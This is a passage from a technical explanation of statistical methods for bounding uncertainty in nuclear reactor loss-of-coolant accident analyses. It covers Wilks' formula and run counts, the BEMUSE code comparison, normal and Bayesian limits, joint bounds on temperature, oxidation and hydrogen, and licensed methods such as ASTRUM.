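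Many organisations have combined the two methods. By 2011 they commonly kept CSAU's general framework, including its expert ranking, but replaced the response surface with runs of the code itself on randomly sampled inputs.

### Inputs fixed at pessimistic values

Analysts usually fix some quantities, such as the break and the equipment failure, at their worst values instead of sampling them. The BEMUSE organisers similarly recommended that participants not vary the size of the break. The IAEA's 2009 safety guide allowed conservative inputs even in a best-estimate analysis with quantified uncertainty.

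Analysts sometimes fix a quantity because nobody can give it a credible distribution. Large pipes in reactors almost never break, so there is little evidence of how likely a break is in one place compared with another. Another reason to fix the break location is that the designer wants the plant to survive a break wherever it happens.

Fixing the break at the worst position, instead of drawing its position at random, changes the population to which the 95 percent refers. Suppose that one large break in ten would occur at the worst position, and that 20 percent of outcomes there and none elsewhere exceed the 2,200 °F limit. If the analyst draws the position at random, 2 percent of all outcomes exceed the limit and the plant meets the 95 percent requirement. If the analyst fixes the break at the worst position, 20 percent exceed the limit and the plant does not meet the requirement.

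A plant that passes with the break fixed at the worst position has a stronger result than the 95/95 figure implies. Suppose one large break in ten occurs at that position, where exactly 5 percent of outcomes exceed the limit, and no outcomes exceed it elsewhere. Then 0.5 percent of outcomes across all large breaks exceed the limit. But the analyst can't report 99.5 percent coverage without estimating how often breaks occur at the worst position, and the position was fixed to avoid making that estimate. Two analyses can therefore both meet 95/95 and differ greatly in strictness, depending on which inputs each one fixed.

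Fixed assumptions can also shift the whole population of temperatures substantially. Boyack and colleagues cite an early study in which analysts removed five of Appendix K's pessimistic assumptions one after another, and the peak temperature during reflood fell by about 700 °F.

It isn't always obvious which value of an input is pessimistic. In one part of BEMUSE, participants changed the same inputs in the same direction and compared the effects. For several inputs, including break size and heat production after shutdown, at least one participant's calculated peak temperature moved in the opposite direction from the others'. The organisers had made some of the changes unrealistically large, beyond the conditions for which the codes had been tested, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, an analyst who fixes an input at a pessimistic value should check its effect with the code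 in use rather than rely on intuition.

### The BEMUSE comparison

BEMUSE tested whether different teams would reach similar answers to the same problem. In the first half, participants analysed a real experiment, test L2-5 at the LOFT facility, in which operators simulated a complete cold-leg break. LOFT was the only integral facility with a nuclear core to run such safety tests. In the second half, the teams analysed a large break at Zion, where they had no measurements to compare their results with.

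Fourteen groups each began with a single realistic calculation of the LOFT test, dividing the facility into between 82 and 673 cells. The calculated peak temperatures ranged from 1,286 to 1,790 °F, while the measured value was about 1,452 °F. Every calculation had met the exercise's threshold for average accuracy, so that threshold was a poor guide to the error in peak temperature, the number that matters for licensing.

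Ten groups then added uncertainty bands. Nine used random sampling. The University of Pisa used its own method, which extrapolates from a code's errors on earlier experiments instead of working from uncertainties in the inputs. This method requires a large database of such errors, which only Pisa had built, and it gives no confidence level. For the first temperature peak, the narrowest band was 248 °F wide and the widest 848 °F. The bands from eight of the ten groups enclosed the measured values for cladding temperature and cooling time. That is encouraging, but it would be more so if the measurements had not already been available for more than twenty years.

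For Zion, the organisers provided the common list of inputs, hoping to bring the results closer together. Fourteen groups from ten countries analysed the same accident in the same plant. Their upper 95/95 limits were all below 2,200 °F but ranged from 1,769 °F to about 2,167 °F, which left margins of between 431 °F and about 33 °F.

Only temperatures between 1,738 and 1,769 °F lay inside all fourteen bands for the overall peak. For the first and second peaks taken separately, no temperature lay inside every band, so for each peak at least one group's band must have missed the true value.

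Much of the disagreement arose before anyone considered uncertainty. The groups' single realistic calculations for Zion differed by up to 254 °F. The groups used six codes, and even those using the same code divided the plant differently and chose different options. In an earlier phase, a Spanish group and a German group that divided the core similarly reduced the power of the hottest fuel by the same proportion. The Spanish group's peak temperature fell by 10 °F and the German group's by 194 °F.

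Differences in how the groups treated inputs added to the spread. Three groups used only inputs from the common list, so they assumed, in effect, that their codes' physical formulas were exact. One of them, from Japan, had an upper limit only 95 °F above its realistic calculation. A Czech group with a longer list had a gap of 430 °F. Other groups included uncertainty in the formulas but gave it ranges that were too narrow, based on judgement instead of experience from testing the code. These choices affected the bounds more than raising the number of runs did.

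Experts disagree about how worrying these differences are. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency judged the methods mature enough for licensing, but also said that the differences raised concerns about the validity of the results and that some participants had not mastered the analysis. Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues (2011) are less concerned in *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation*. They consider it acceptable for people with different levels of experience to calculate different bands, and point out that users of conservative codes would also disagree with one another.

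Their comparison with conservative codes is fair, since users of those codes also have to divide up the plant and choose options. But inexperience is a weak excuse, because the band is meant to express what the team doesn't know. A team that is less sure of its code should report a wider band, and some of the BEMUSE teams reported narrow ones. The results are also a reason not to rely on a single team's bound, which is often all a regulator receives, unless someone has examined its inputs closely. The agency recommended that analysts first improve the realistic calculation, then justify the inputs and their ranges, and only then consider the number of runs.

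## Choosing the number of runs

Once analysts have settled the inputs and their ranges, they can use Wilks' formula to calculate the number of runs from the coverage and confidence they need and the rank of the result they will use as the bound. The calculation is simple. The formula holds for any continuous distribution, so analysts don't need to know beforehand how the calculated temperatures will be distributed.

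The formula comes from factory inspection. Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control, wanted limits to contain a stated share of a product with a stated confidence. The mathematician Samuel Wilks showed in 1941 that order statistics could serve as these limits, as Mendizábal Sanz recounts. An order statistic is a sample value identified by its rank, such as the largest or second largest.

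GRS brought the formula into nuclear work about half a century later. Mendizábal Sanz dates its first use there to the end of the 1980s, while *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2018) dates it to the beginning of the 1990s.

### The highest run as the bound

A random run falls below the population's 0.95 quantile with probability 0.95, so n independent runs all do so with probability 0.95ⁿ. As in the urn example, that is the only case in which the highest run covers less than 95 percent of outcomes. So the confidence is:

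Confidence = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 58 runs, 0.95ⁿ is 0.0510 and the confidence is 94.9 percent, just short of the requirement. With 59 runs it is 0.0485 and the confidence is 95.2 percent. For other levels, the analyst solves the equation for n and rounds up:

n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(coverage)

For 95/95 the right-hand side is 58.4. Pál and Makai (2002) round this to 58 in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, although they note that engineers use 59. The difference hardly matters for safety, but 58 runs don't strictly meet the criterion.

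Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra runs than raising the coverage. Each additional run multiplies the chance of a bad bound by 0.95, so adding 31 runs to the original 59 cuts that chance from 5 percent to 1 percent. The resulting 90 runs give 95 percent coverage at 99 percent confidence. For 99 percent coverage, at least one run must land in the hottest 1 percent of outcomes instead of the hottest 5 percent, which is a fifth as likely on each run. That takes 299 runs at 95 percent confidence, about five times as many as 95 percent coverage requires. The number of runs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the fraction of outcomes left uncovered.

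Suppose the analyst of the invented plant makes 59 new runs, and the three highest results are 2,012, 1,958 and 1,931 °F. The 95/95 bound is 2,012 °F, which is 188 degrees below the limit.

Mui and Kozlowski (2017), in *Confirmation of Wilks' Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling*, checked the formula on a real accident code. They modelled an experiment in which water sprays cooled an electrically heated, full-size mock-up of a fuel assembly. They varied 31 inputs at random and ran the NRC's TRACE code 1,000 times with uniform input distributions and 1,000 times with normal ones. They treated each set of 1,000 temperatures as the whole population, so they knew its 95th percentile, and drew 1,000 small samples from it.

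The highest of 59 runs exceeded the 95th percentile in 949 samples for the uniform inputs and 948 for the normal inputs. Both counts are slightly below 950, but such counts typically vary by about 7 by chance. Pál and Makai got a similar 949 out of 1,000 with samples of 58 from a strongly skewed distribution. These tests confirm that the arithmetic works for very different populations, but they can't show that TRACE calculates the right temperatures.

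### Using a lower-ranked run

One extreme run can push the highest value far above the quantile. An analyst who can do more runs may prefer to use the second or third highest value as the bound.

The second-highest run falls below the quantile if no run exceeds it or exactly one does. The first case has probability 0.95ⁿ. The second has probability n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n runs could be the one that exceeds the quantile. With 93 runs the probabilities are 0.85 and 4.15 percent, just under 5 percent in total. With 92 the total is 5.2 percent, so 93 is the minimum.

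The same reasoning applies further down the ranking. The k-th highest run is too low if fewer than k runs exceed the quantile, so the analyst adds the probabilities of having 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k − 1 such runs:

Confidence = 1 − Σ C(n, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs are hot. For k = 1 the sum has a single term and gives the earlier formula.

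The table lists the smallest sufficient number of runs. Its last column, from *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017), gives the average bound that the formula produced for a normal population, in standard deviations above the mean. The true quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean for 95 percent coverage and 2.326 for 99 percent.

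| Coverage / confidence | Run used as the bound | Runs needed | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 95 | Highest | 59 | 2.31 |
| 95 / 95 | Second highest | 93 | 2.12 |
| 95 / 95 | Third highest | 124 | 2.03 |
| 95 / 95 | Fourth highest | 153 | 1.99 |
| 95 / 95 | Fifth highest | 181 | 1.95 |
| 95 / 99 | Highest | 90 | 2.47 |
| 99 / 95 | Highest | 299 | 2.87 |

All five 95/95 rows meet the same requirement, but with more runs the bound is closer to the true quantile on average and varies less between samples. If the invented plant's temperatures have a standard deviation of about 140 °F, going from 59 runs to 153 lowers the average bound by about 45 °F. The next 28 runs lower it by only about 5 °F more.

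The two studies disagree about whether the extra runs are worthwhile. Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for a safety code at Idaho National Laboratory, as a compromise between computing time and accuracy. Mui and Kozlowski see no benefit in lower ranks for licensing, because they think the most extreme value is what shows that a model is conservative. But the criterion requires 95 percent coverage, and the fourth-highest of 153 runs meets it as fully as the highest of 59. The extra runs help when a plant's true quantile is only a little below the limit, since a needlessly high bound could exceed that limit, but they make little difference when the plant has hundreds of degrees to spare.

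An analyst who only needs to know whether the plant passes can count the runs that exceed 2,200 °F instead of ranking temperatures. The highest temperature in 59 runs is within the limit exactly when no run exceeds it, so the 59 runs form a zero-failure test, in which the number of trials is fixed and a single violation fails the plant. Similarly, a test with 93 runs allows one violation, and a test with 124 allows two.

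Mendizábal Sanz explains that counting violations leads to the same conclusions as the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for bounding an unknown proportion. With 59 runs and no violations, the interval's 95 percent upper limit on the chance of a violation is 4.95 percent. An analyst has only the count when each trial just passes or fails, but when the code gives a temperature, ranking the results also shows how much margin remains.

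### Why a two-sided interval also needs 93 runs

Cladding temperature has only an upper limit, but an analyst may want both a lower and an upper bound, for instance to compare a calculation with a measurement. The simplest choice is to use the lowest and highest results as the bounds. Meeting the 95/95 criterion this way takes 93 runs, the same number as a one-sided bound set at the second-highest result.

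The reason comes from sorting the n results by temperature, which divides the population into n + 1 slices: one below the lowest result, one between each pair of neighbours and one above the highest. The slices vary in size from sample to sample, but before the runs are made, each slice is as likely as any other to be large, whatever the shape of the distribution. Likewise, every pair of slices has the same chance of reaching any given combined size.

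The band from the lowest run to the highest leaves out two slices, one at each end, and a bound at the second-highest run leaves out two at the top. The share of outcomes left out therefore has the same probability distribution in both cases, and it takes 93 runs to keep it within 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. A bound at the highest run leaves out only one slice, so 59 runs are enough.

A band from 93 runs contains 95 percent of outcomes in total, but most of the missing 5 percent may lie at one end. An analyst who wants no more than 2.5 percent left out at each end needs at least 146 runs. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó, 2026) compares the two requirements in simulations at 90 percent confidence. Bands from the lowest to the highest value contained the required total share of outcomes in about 90 percent of samples, but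 included both corresponding quantiles in only about 73 percent.

Mendizábal Sanz describes a way to get a two-sided 95/95 band from 59 random runs plus one run with every input at its central value. The analyst measures how far each random run's output is from the central run's output. The largest of these distances is a one-sided 95/95 bound on the distance, so a band that extends that far on both sides of the central output meets the 95/95 criterion.

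In the invented plant, the central run gave 1,620 °F, and the highest of the 59 runs was 392 degrees above it. If no run was more than 392 degrees below it, the band goes from 1,228 to 2,012 °F. This method saves 33 runs, but the band may be much wider than necessary at one end.

### Conditions for using the formula

The runs must be independent random draws from the distribution that the analyst has stated. Inputs within a run may depend on each other, as long as the analyst samples them jointly to reflect that dependence. If the analyst leaves out runs in which the code crashed, the remaining runs may no longer follow the stated distribution. For example, if crashes are more common at high temperatures, the remaining runs will underrepresent those temperatures.

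Some sampling schemes change how often hot cases appear in order to learn more about them. Their estimates are often more precise than Wilks' bound but need their own formulas. Most of those formulas are accurate only for large samples, which Mendizábal Sanz considers a possible drawback in licensing.

The output must also be continuous, so that two runs practically never give the same value. Calculated temperatures are close enough to continuous. If many runs do give the same value, the formula still gives a minimum for the confidence, provided that the coverage includes outcomes equal to the bound. The mathematicians Henry Scheffé and John Tukey justified this wider use after Wilks' paper appeared. The formula as given here applies to a single output, so it is not enough on its own when an analyst must meet several limits at once.

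Finally, the analyst must fix the number of runs and the rank before seeing any results. Suppose the invented plant's analyst sees the 59 results, dismisses the run at 2,012 °F as an outlier, and reports the second-highest value, 1,958 °F. The second-highest of 59 runs has a confidence of only 80 percent, so someone who always chose that rank would report a bound with too little coverage in one analysis out of five. If the analyst chooses the rank after seeing the results, the confidence depends on how they choose, and the formula doesn't give it.

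### Limits based on a normal distribution

Wilks' formula uses the ranking of the results and ignores most of the information in their values. Herbert Robbins later proved, as Pál and Makai note, that only order statistics can give tolerance limits that hold for every distribution. A method that gets a tighter bound from the same runs must therefore either assume something about the distribution or give only an approximate guarantee.

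The most familiar assumption is that the output is normally distributed. The bound is then the sample mean plus k times the sample standard deviation, as in the earlier example with ten runs, where k was 2.91. For 95/95, the exact value of k is the 0.95 quantile of a non-central t-distribution, which accounts for the combined sampling error in the mean and standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of runs. With 59 runs, k is 2.03, and it approaches 1.645 as the number of runs grows.

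The 59 runs of the invented plant have a mean of 1,694 °F and a standard deviation of 138 °F. The normal limit is 1,694 + 2.03 × 138, or 1,974 °F. Wilks' bound from the same runs is 2,012 °F, so assuming normality lowers the bound by 38 °F. The analyst could instead use the assumption to do fewer runs, since a normal limit from about 24 runs is on average as low as Wilks' bound from 59.

The saving depends on the shape of the hot tail, where an analyst has the fewest results to check it against. Mui and Kozlowski report that their 1,000 TRACE runs with normally distributed inputs gave temperatures with a mean of 1,762 °F and a standard deviation of 106 °F. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would have a 95th percentile of about 1,936 °F, but the actual 95th percentile was 1,949 °F because the temperatures had a longer tail on the hot side. Normal inputs don't guarantee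 a normal output when a code responds to them nonlinearly.

The thirteen-degree error is small, but it noticeably lowers the confidence. By a rough calculation, a normal limit from 59 of those runs would reach the true percentile in about 85 percent of samples instead of 95. More runs would make this worse, because the bound settles near 1,936 °F as k shrinks towards 1.645. An analyst with thousands of runs would almost always report a bound that is too low. Wilks' bound stays valid for any number of runs if the analyst chooses the rank from the formula.

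Mendizábal Sanz argues that a safety case should presume that the output is not normal, and that an analyst who wants to use a normal limit should have to prove otherwise. In the usual statistical tests, normality is the default assumption and is rejected only on strong evidence, which a small sample rarely provides. He would allow a normal limit without that proof if the analyst showed that it was more pessimistic than a distribution-free one.

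Some analysts first transform the results, for example by taking logarithms, to make them look more normally distributed. Blatman and colleagues reject this for small samples because a few results can't confirm that the transformation works in the tail. They studied radioactive contamination in old nuclear buildings, where there may be only about ten measurements, and used inequalities that assume much less about the distribution.

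One of these inequalities holds for any distribution with a finite mean and standard deviation, and puts the 95 percent bound 4.36 standard deviations above the mean. Another assumes that the distribution has a single peak, which lowers the bound to about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. Both use the population's true mean and standard deviation, which have to be estimated, so Blatman and colleagues allow for errors in the estimates by recalculating the bound on many random resamples of the data.

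Even without that allowance, the two inequalities would give bounds of about 2,295 °F and 2,095 °F for the invented plant. The plant would fail on the first bound, although it passes easily by Wilks' method. The inequalities are therefore mainly useful when there are too few results to use Wilks' formula.

### Surrogate models and large samples

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of the accident code, such as the response surface in the CSAU demonstration. The demonstration's formula for the blowdown peak was fitted to 184 calculated temperatures, about three times the 59 used in Wilks' method. Once fitted, a surrogate gives further results with almost no computation, so it is most useful when analysts want many results for the same accident, such as at 99 percent coverage or with a different range for one input.

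A confidence figure calculated from a surrogate's results doesn't include the difference between the surrogate and the code, so the analyst has to estimate that difference and add it. Wilks' method avoids this problem because every result comes from the code itself.

If the code is fast enough, analysts can run it many times. With 1,000 runs, they can use the formula to take the 39th-highest result as the 95/95 bound, which on average covers 96.1 percent of outcomes. The highest of 59 results covers 98.3 percent on average, so the larger sample removes most of the excess over 95 percent.

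This approach needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution and no approximation to the code, but many accident codes are too slow for it. Analysts who can do only a few hundred runs must still account for sampling error, but they can choose a lower rank and get a bound much closer to the quantile than 59 runs would give.

### Bayesian limits

A Bayesian analyst can put a prior distribution on the probability that an outcome exceeds the limit and update it with the number of runs that exceeded the limit. The plant passes if the updated distribution gives at least a 95 percent probability that at most 5 percent of outcomes exceed the limit.

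With a uniform prior, which treats every exceedance probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, 58 runs without a violation are enough, one fewer than Wilks' formula requires. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 100 percent and requires only about 38 such runs. The difference of about 20 runs comes entirely from the choice of prior.

Mendizábal Sanz translates these priors into imaginary earlier trials. The uniform prior is like having seen one violation in two trials, and the Jeffreys prior is like half a violation in one trial. Wilks' method gives the same answer as a prior equivalent to one violation in one trial, which helps explain why the method is cautious.

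An analyst may also have earlier evidence, such as an analysis of the same accident in a very similar plant. If that analysis had 30 runs without a violation, an analyst who started from a uniform prior and counted those runs in full would need only 28 new ones. The regulator would have to agree that the plants were similar enough. Mendizábal Sanz warns that justifying the prior could take more effort than the gain in margin is worth. A sceptical regulator could also require a pessimistic prior, which would raise the number of runs above 59.

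The method that Pourmohamad and colleagues published in March 2026 is Bayesian in form but needs neither a prior based on earlier evidence nor an assumed distribution. It assigns a penalty to each candidate value of the 0.95 quantile. Each result adds 0.95 per degree if it is above the candidate and 0.05 per degree if it is below. The total is lowest when about 95 percent of the results lie below the candidate. The method then converts these penalties into a probability distribution that gives more weight to candidates with lower penalties, and takes a high percentile of that distribution as the bound.

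A setting called the learning rate determines how widely this distribution spreads, and so how cautious the bound is. To choose it, the method draws many resamples from the original results and treats the original sample's quantile as the true value. It then adjusts the learning rate until the share of resamples whose bounds reach that quantile matches the required confidence.

In simulations with a target confidence of 90 percent, the method's actual confidence stayed close to the target for four very different distributions. With 45 results from a normal population, its average bound for 95 percent coverage was 2.03 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.21 for Wilks' method. The gain was larger when extreme values were common, and in one such population the average bound was 7.2, compared with 12.9 for Wilks' method. The method also kept its confidence near 90 percent with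 somewhat fewer results than Wilks' method requires.

These are sizeable reductions, but the guarantee is weaker. Wilks' formula is exact at any sample size, while the proof for the calibrated method applies only as the sample grows without limit. The evidence for its performance in small samples comes from simulations, which didn't include 95 percent confidence. Resampling also provides no information about temperatures above the highest in the sample.

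In one of the paper's three applications, with 15 measurements of lead in air, the automatic calibration failed because the learning rate kept drifting towards zero. The researchers had to search for a workable value in steps they chose by hand. The resulting bound was 436 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 1,000 from Wilks' method. None of the applications was nuclear, so a company that wanted to use the paper's method for a licensing analysis would have to show that it keeps 95 percent confidence on outputs like those of an accident code. The company could reasonably start by repeating Mui and Kozlowski's test, with small samples from a large set of code runs.

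## Testing several safety limits at once

Wilks' formula, as used so far, bounds one output, but the US rule sets numerical limits on three: cladding temperature, oxidation and hydrogen. Every run of an accident code can give all three values, so an analyst can get a separate 95/95 bound on each from the same 59 runs. But those three bounds don't show that 95 percent of outcomes meet all three limits at once.

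### Why separate bounds are not enough

A claim about several limits needs joint coverage, the share of outcomes that lie within every bound. In this example, each ticket in the urn bears both a temperature and an oxidation value. One bound covers exactly 95 percent of the temperatures, and another covers exactly 95 percent of the oxidation values. The share of tickets within both bounds is 95 percent if the same tickets exceed both, but only 90 percent if no ticket exceeds both.

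Confidence falls in the same way. Each bound may be too low in 5 percent of analyses, and the temperature and oxidation bounds may be too low in different analyses. Both bounds may therefore have their required coverage in as few as 90 percent of analyses.

Shockling measured this loss in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, using about 2,700 results from Westinghouse's large-break analyses. Treating these results as the whole population gave known 95th percentiles of 1,771 °F for temperature and 1.96 percent for oxidation. In 10,000 random samples of 59 results, the highest temperature reached its 95th percentile 94.9 percent of the time, and the highest oxidation value reached its own 95.5 percent of the time. Both did so in only 92.3 percent of samples. The confidence that the two bounds jointly cover 95 percent of outcomes is at most that high, because each bound can reach its own 95th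 percentile while the two together still exclude up to 10 percent of outcomes.

Separate tests can approve a system that a joint test rejects. In *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, Pál and Makai (2013) drew two outputs for each of 100 runs from a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, and set limits two standard deviations either side of the mean. Each output violated its limits once, in different runs. One violation in 100 runs supports a coverage of at least 95.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, so each output passes on its own. But two of the 100 runs contained a violation, which supports only 93.8 percent, so the pair fails. Rejecting the pair was correct, because the true joint coverage in this example is about 92 percent, below the required 95 percent.

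An analyst could fix the problem by making each test stricter. If each of two outputs has a bound with 97.5 percent coverage and 97.5 percent confidence, the two bounds together leave out at most 5 percent of outcomes, and they fail to do so in at most 5 percent of analyses. That takes 146 runs, and the same approach takes 244 for three outputs.

### Joint bounds from the largest values

In 2003, Attila Guba, Mihály Makai and Lénárd Pál published a method that needs less computation. According to Shockling, best-estimate methods moved towards order statistics after this paper appeared. Pál and Makai give the same result in their preprint and prove that it holds for any continuous joint distribution, however the outputs depend on each other.

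The analyst puts the outputs in a fixed order, say temperature, oxidation and hydrogen. The highest temperature in the sample becomes the temperature bound, and the analyst sets aside the run that produced it. The highest oxidation value among the remaining runs becomes the oxidation bound, and the analyst sets that run aside too. The highest hydrogen value among the runs still left becomes the hydrogen bound. To calculate the confidence that at least 95 percent of outcomes lie within all the bounds, the analyst uses the formula for bounding a single output with a lower-ranked run, but replaces the rank with the number of outputs. Two outputs need 93 runs, the same number needed to use the second-highest value of one output as its bound, and three outputs need 124.

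| Outputs bounded jointly | Runs needed with stricter separate bounds | Runs needed with joint bounds | Confidence of joint bounds from only 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 95 percent |
| 2 | 146 | 93 | 80 percent |
| 3 | 244 | 124 | 57 percent |

The numbers match because, as with two-sided intervals, they depend on how many slices of the population the bounds cut off. A bound at the highest temperature cuts off one slice. The other runs are a random sample of the outcomes that remain, so a bound at their highest oxidation cuts off one more slice of the same kind. Bounding two outputs therefore cuts off two slices, as does bounding one output at its second-highest value.

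Two-sided bounds exclude a region at both ends of each output's range, so they require more runs than one-sided bounds. Pál and Makai list 93, 153 and 207 runs for two-sided bounds on one, two and three outputs, although the exact minimum for three is 208. These figures are easy to confuse with the one-sided ones, which apply to cladding because it needs only upper bounds.

The order of the outputs doesn't affect the confidence, but it can change the bounds. Suppose the analyst of the invented plant makes 93 runs, and one run has both the highest temperature, 2,040 °F, and the highest oxidation, 7.1 percent. The next highest values are 2,012 °F and 6.4 percent. Starting with temperature gives bounds of 2,040 °F and 6.4 percent, while starting with oxidation gives 2,012 °F and 7.1 percent. Either pair is valid if the analyst chose the order before seeing the results. Reporting the highest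 value of each output, 2,040 °F and 7.1 percent, is simpler and can only raise the joint coverage.

With more runs, an analyst can use lower-ranked values here too, but must count the slices for all the outputs together. Shockling uses the second-highest temperature and the second-highest oxidation value from 124 runs. In the simulation, both values reached their own 95th percentiles in 98.1 percent of samples. However, two second-highest values can cut off four slices, so 124 runs guarantee only 87 percent confidence that 95 percent of outcomes lie within both bounds. Using those ranks to guarantee joint 95/95 coverage requires 153 runs.

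A joint claim also raises the reported temperature. The third-highest of 124 runs is enough for a claim about temperature alone, and in Shockling's population it averaged 1,859 °F. Covering oxidation as well means using the second-highest, which averaged 1,906 °F, or 47 °F more.

### Scoring each run as a pass or a fail

An analyst may only need to know whether the plant meets the limits regulators have already set. Each run can then be scored as a violation if it breaks any limit and as a success otherwise. A run that exceeds both the temperature and oxidation limits counts as one violation. Because the runs are independent and each has the same unknown chance of a violation, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution, however many limits there are.

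If more than 5 percent of outcomes break at least one limit, the chance that 59 runs all stay within every limit is less than 5 percent. So 59 runs without a violation support a joint 95/95 claim for any number of limits. This is the zero-failure test from the single-output case, with failure now defined as breaking at least one limit. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, call it the sign test because it uses only the sign of the difference between each limit and the calculated value. They recommend it over tolerance limits, partly because the highest calculated value changes when the analysis is repeated.

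Here 59 runs are enough, while joint bounds on three outputs need 124, because the legal limits were set before the first run and don't move with the results. Joint bounds are fitted to the sample, as close to the observed values as the method allows, and each additional output adds another way for the bounds to leave out too much of the population. An analyst who saw that every temperature was below 2,020 °F and then replaced the 2,200 °F limit with 2,020 °F would lose the advantage of a fixed limit.

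As in the single-output case, counting violations gives no numerical bounds and doesn't show the plant's margin. The analyst can still report the highest of the 59 temperatures as a 95/95 bound on temperature alone, but can't combine it with the highest oxidation and hydrogen values in a joint 95/95 statement. If someone later finds an error in the code that requires, say, a 40 °F correction, the company can use a temperature bound to judge whether the correction fits within the margin. With only the pass-or-fail result, it has to go back to the individual runs.

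Adding limits makes it harder for a good plant to pass, even though it doesn't increase the number of runs required. Suppose that 0.5 percent of outcomes exceed the temperature limit. The plant passes a 59-run test of that limit 74 percent of the time. If another 0.5 percent exceed the oxidation limit and a further 0.5 percent exceed the hydrogen limit, 98.5 percent of outcomes still meet all three limits, but the plant passes a 59-run test of all three only 41 percent of the time. With 124 runs and two violations allowed, it would pass 71 percent of the time.

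The number of violations allowed should come from the exact binomial calculation. Pál and Makai printed a table based on a normal approximation, which accepts two violations in 120 runs. The exact confidence in that case is 94.2 percent, slightly below the required 95, and allowing two violations requires at least 124 runs. The table also accepts two in 110 runs, where the confidence is 91.7 percent. It has eleven entries, for samples of 100 to 200 runs, and eight of them allow one violation too many. The table appears again in the 2013 paper, next to exact limits for 100 runs that correctly allow only one violation.

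Pál and Makai acknowledge as a drawback that the exact method's real confidence is often higher than the stated level. For a regulator, this error is in the safe direction. It occurs because violations come in whole numbers, so a test can't always use all of its permitted 5 percent risk. With 100 runs and one violation allowed, for example, the confidence is 96.3 percent. Allowing one violation requires only 93 runs, but the extra seven are too few to allow a second.

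### Whether correlated outputs need fewer runs

Hot cladding oxidises faster, so temperature and oxidation tend to rise together. If the runs were always in the same order for both, the same run would have the highest temperature and the most oxidation. The two bounds would then exclude the same possible outcomes, and 59 runs would be enough. This case does not by itself show that strongly correlated outputs need fewer than the 93 or 124 runs in the formula.

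The argument is sound in principle. Pál and Makai simulated two normally distributed outputs and set bounds 2.5 sample standard deviations either side of the true mean, which was zero. With 100 runs, the bounds reached 96 percent joint coverage in 88 percent of cases when the correlation between the outputs was 0.1, and in 96 percent of cases when it was 0.9.

The saving in runs may be small in practice. The correlation in Shockling's data was 0.723, but both bounds from 59 runs reached their percentiles only 92.3 percent of the time. The figure would have been about 90.6 percent for independent outputs and about 95 percent for perfectly matched ones, so the correlation made up less than half of the difference. The number of runs needed depends on whether the extreme values of both outputs occur in the same cases, but a correlation coefficient describes the whole population. A sample of 93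 runs has only about five results in the hottest 5 percent, too few to show whether the extremes coincide.

Pál and Makai's advice on dependence can mislead in the other direction. They write that analysts may test outputs separately if the outputs are independent, and they criticise an earlier GRS run count for several outputs as correct only in that case. But the coverages of independent outputs multiply, so two outputs that each just meet the 95 percent requirement have a joint coverage of only 90.25 percent, which is below the requirement.

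The CSAU team's physical argument for bounding only the temperature makes the other bounds unnecessary, which a correlation coefficient can't do. The argument fails, however, for a plant whose temperature bound is above the point where cladding starts to react with steam. The sign test is also useful here, because any overlap between violations improves its result and the analyst doesn't have to estimate the overlap.

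### The choice in licensed methods

Westinghouse's 2004 method, the Automated Statistical Treatment of Uncertainty Method (ASTRUM), sets joint bounds on peak cladding temperature, the highest local oxidation, and oxidation across the whole core, which determines how much hydrogen forms. The formula requires 124 runs for three outputs, and ASTRUM is generally described as a 124-run method. The charts in Shockling's study are consistent with that description, since they cover 2,728 temperatures, or 22 sets of 124.

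NRC reviewers accepted the approach. In the *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004), they noted that it gives a single statement of uncertainty for all the numerical criteria. Westinghouse's previous method used a response surface and needed separate corrections afterwards for effects the surface left out. The reviewers explained that ASTRUM doesn't need these corrections, including for its oxidation results, because each run follows the accident from start to finish.

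The staff also considered the 95th percentile "appropriately high" because the analysis covers only large breaks and already assumes that a piece of safety equipment fails. They saw no need for a higher probability to ensure a safe design. This reasoning is closer to an argument from risk than the 1989 guide's appeal to standard engineering practice.

The NRC approved the other major method twice. The original version, Framatome ANP's *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology for Pressurized Water Reactors* (2003), is generally known as a 59-run method. AREVA later revised it, and the NRC issued its final safety evaluation of the revision in June 2016 (*AREVA, Inc. Regarding Final Safety Evaluation for Topical Report EMF-2103(P), Revision 3*).

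Analyses with 59 and 124 runs support different claims, so the smaller count is not necessarily less strict. With 59 runs, a company can set a 95/95 bound on temperature alone. If none of those runs violates any limit, it can instead claim at the 95/95 level that the plant meets all its limits together. But if it reports the highest temperature, oxidation and hydrogen values from the 59 runs as joint bounds, the guaranteed confidence is only 57 percent.

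## Reading the result and ruling out repeated attempts

A company that has finished its 59 or 124 runs has one bound to compare with the safety limit. Different random inputs would have given a different bound, perhaps 100 °F higher or lower, for the same plant and the same code. Regulators have to read the result with that variation in mind and make sure the company didn't repeat the analysis until it got a bound it liked.

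### How much one bound can vary

Shockling measured the variation by resampling the Westinghouse population of about 2,700 temperatures, whose 95th percentile is 1,771 °F. For each of three sample sizes, Shockling drew 10,000 random samples, each representing a separate analysis of the same accident.

| Runs | Result used as the bound | Average bound | Average excess over 1,771 °F | Standard deviation of the bound |
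|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest | 1,921 °F | 150 °F | 101 °F |
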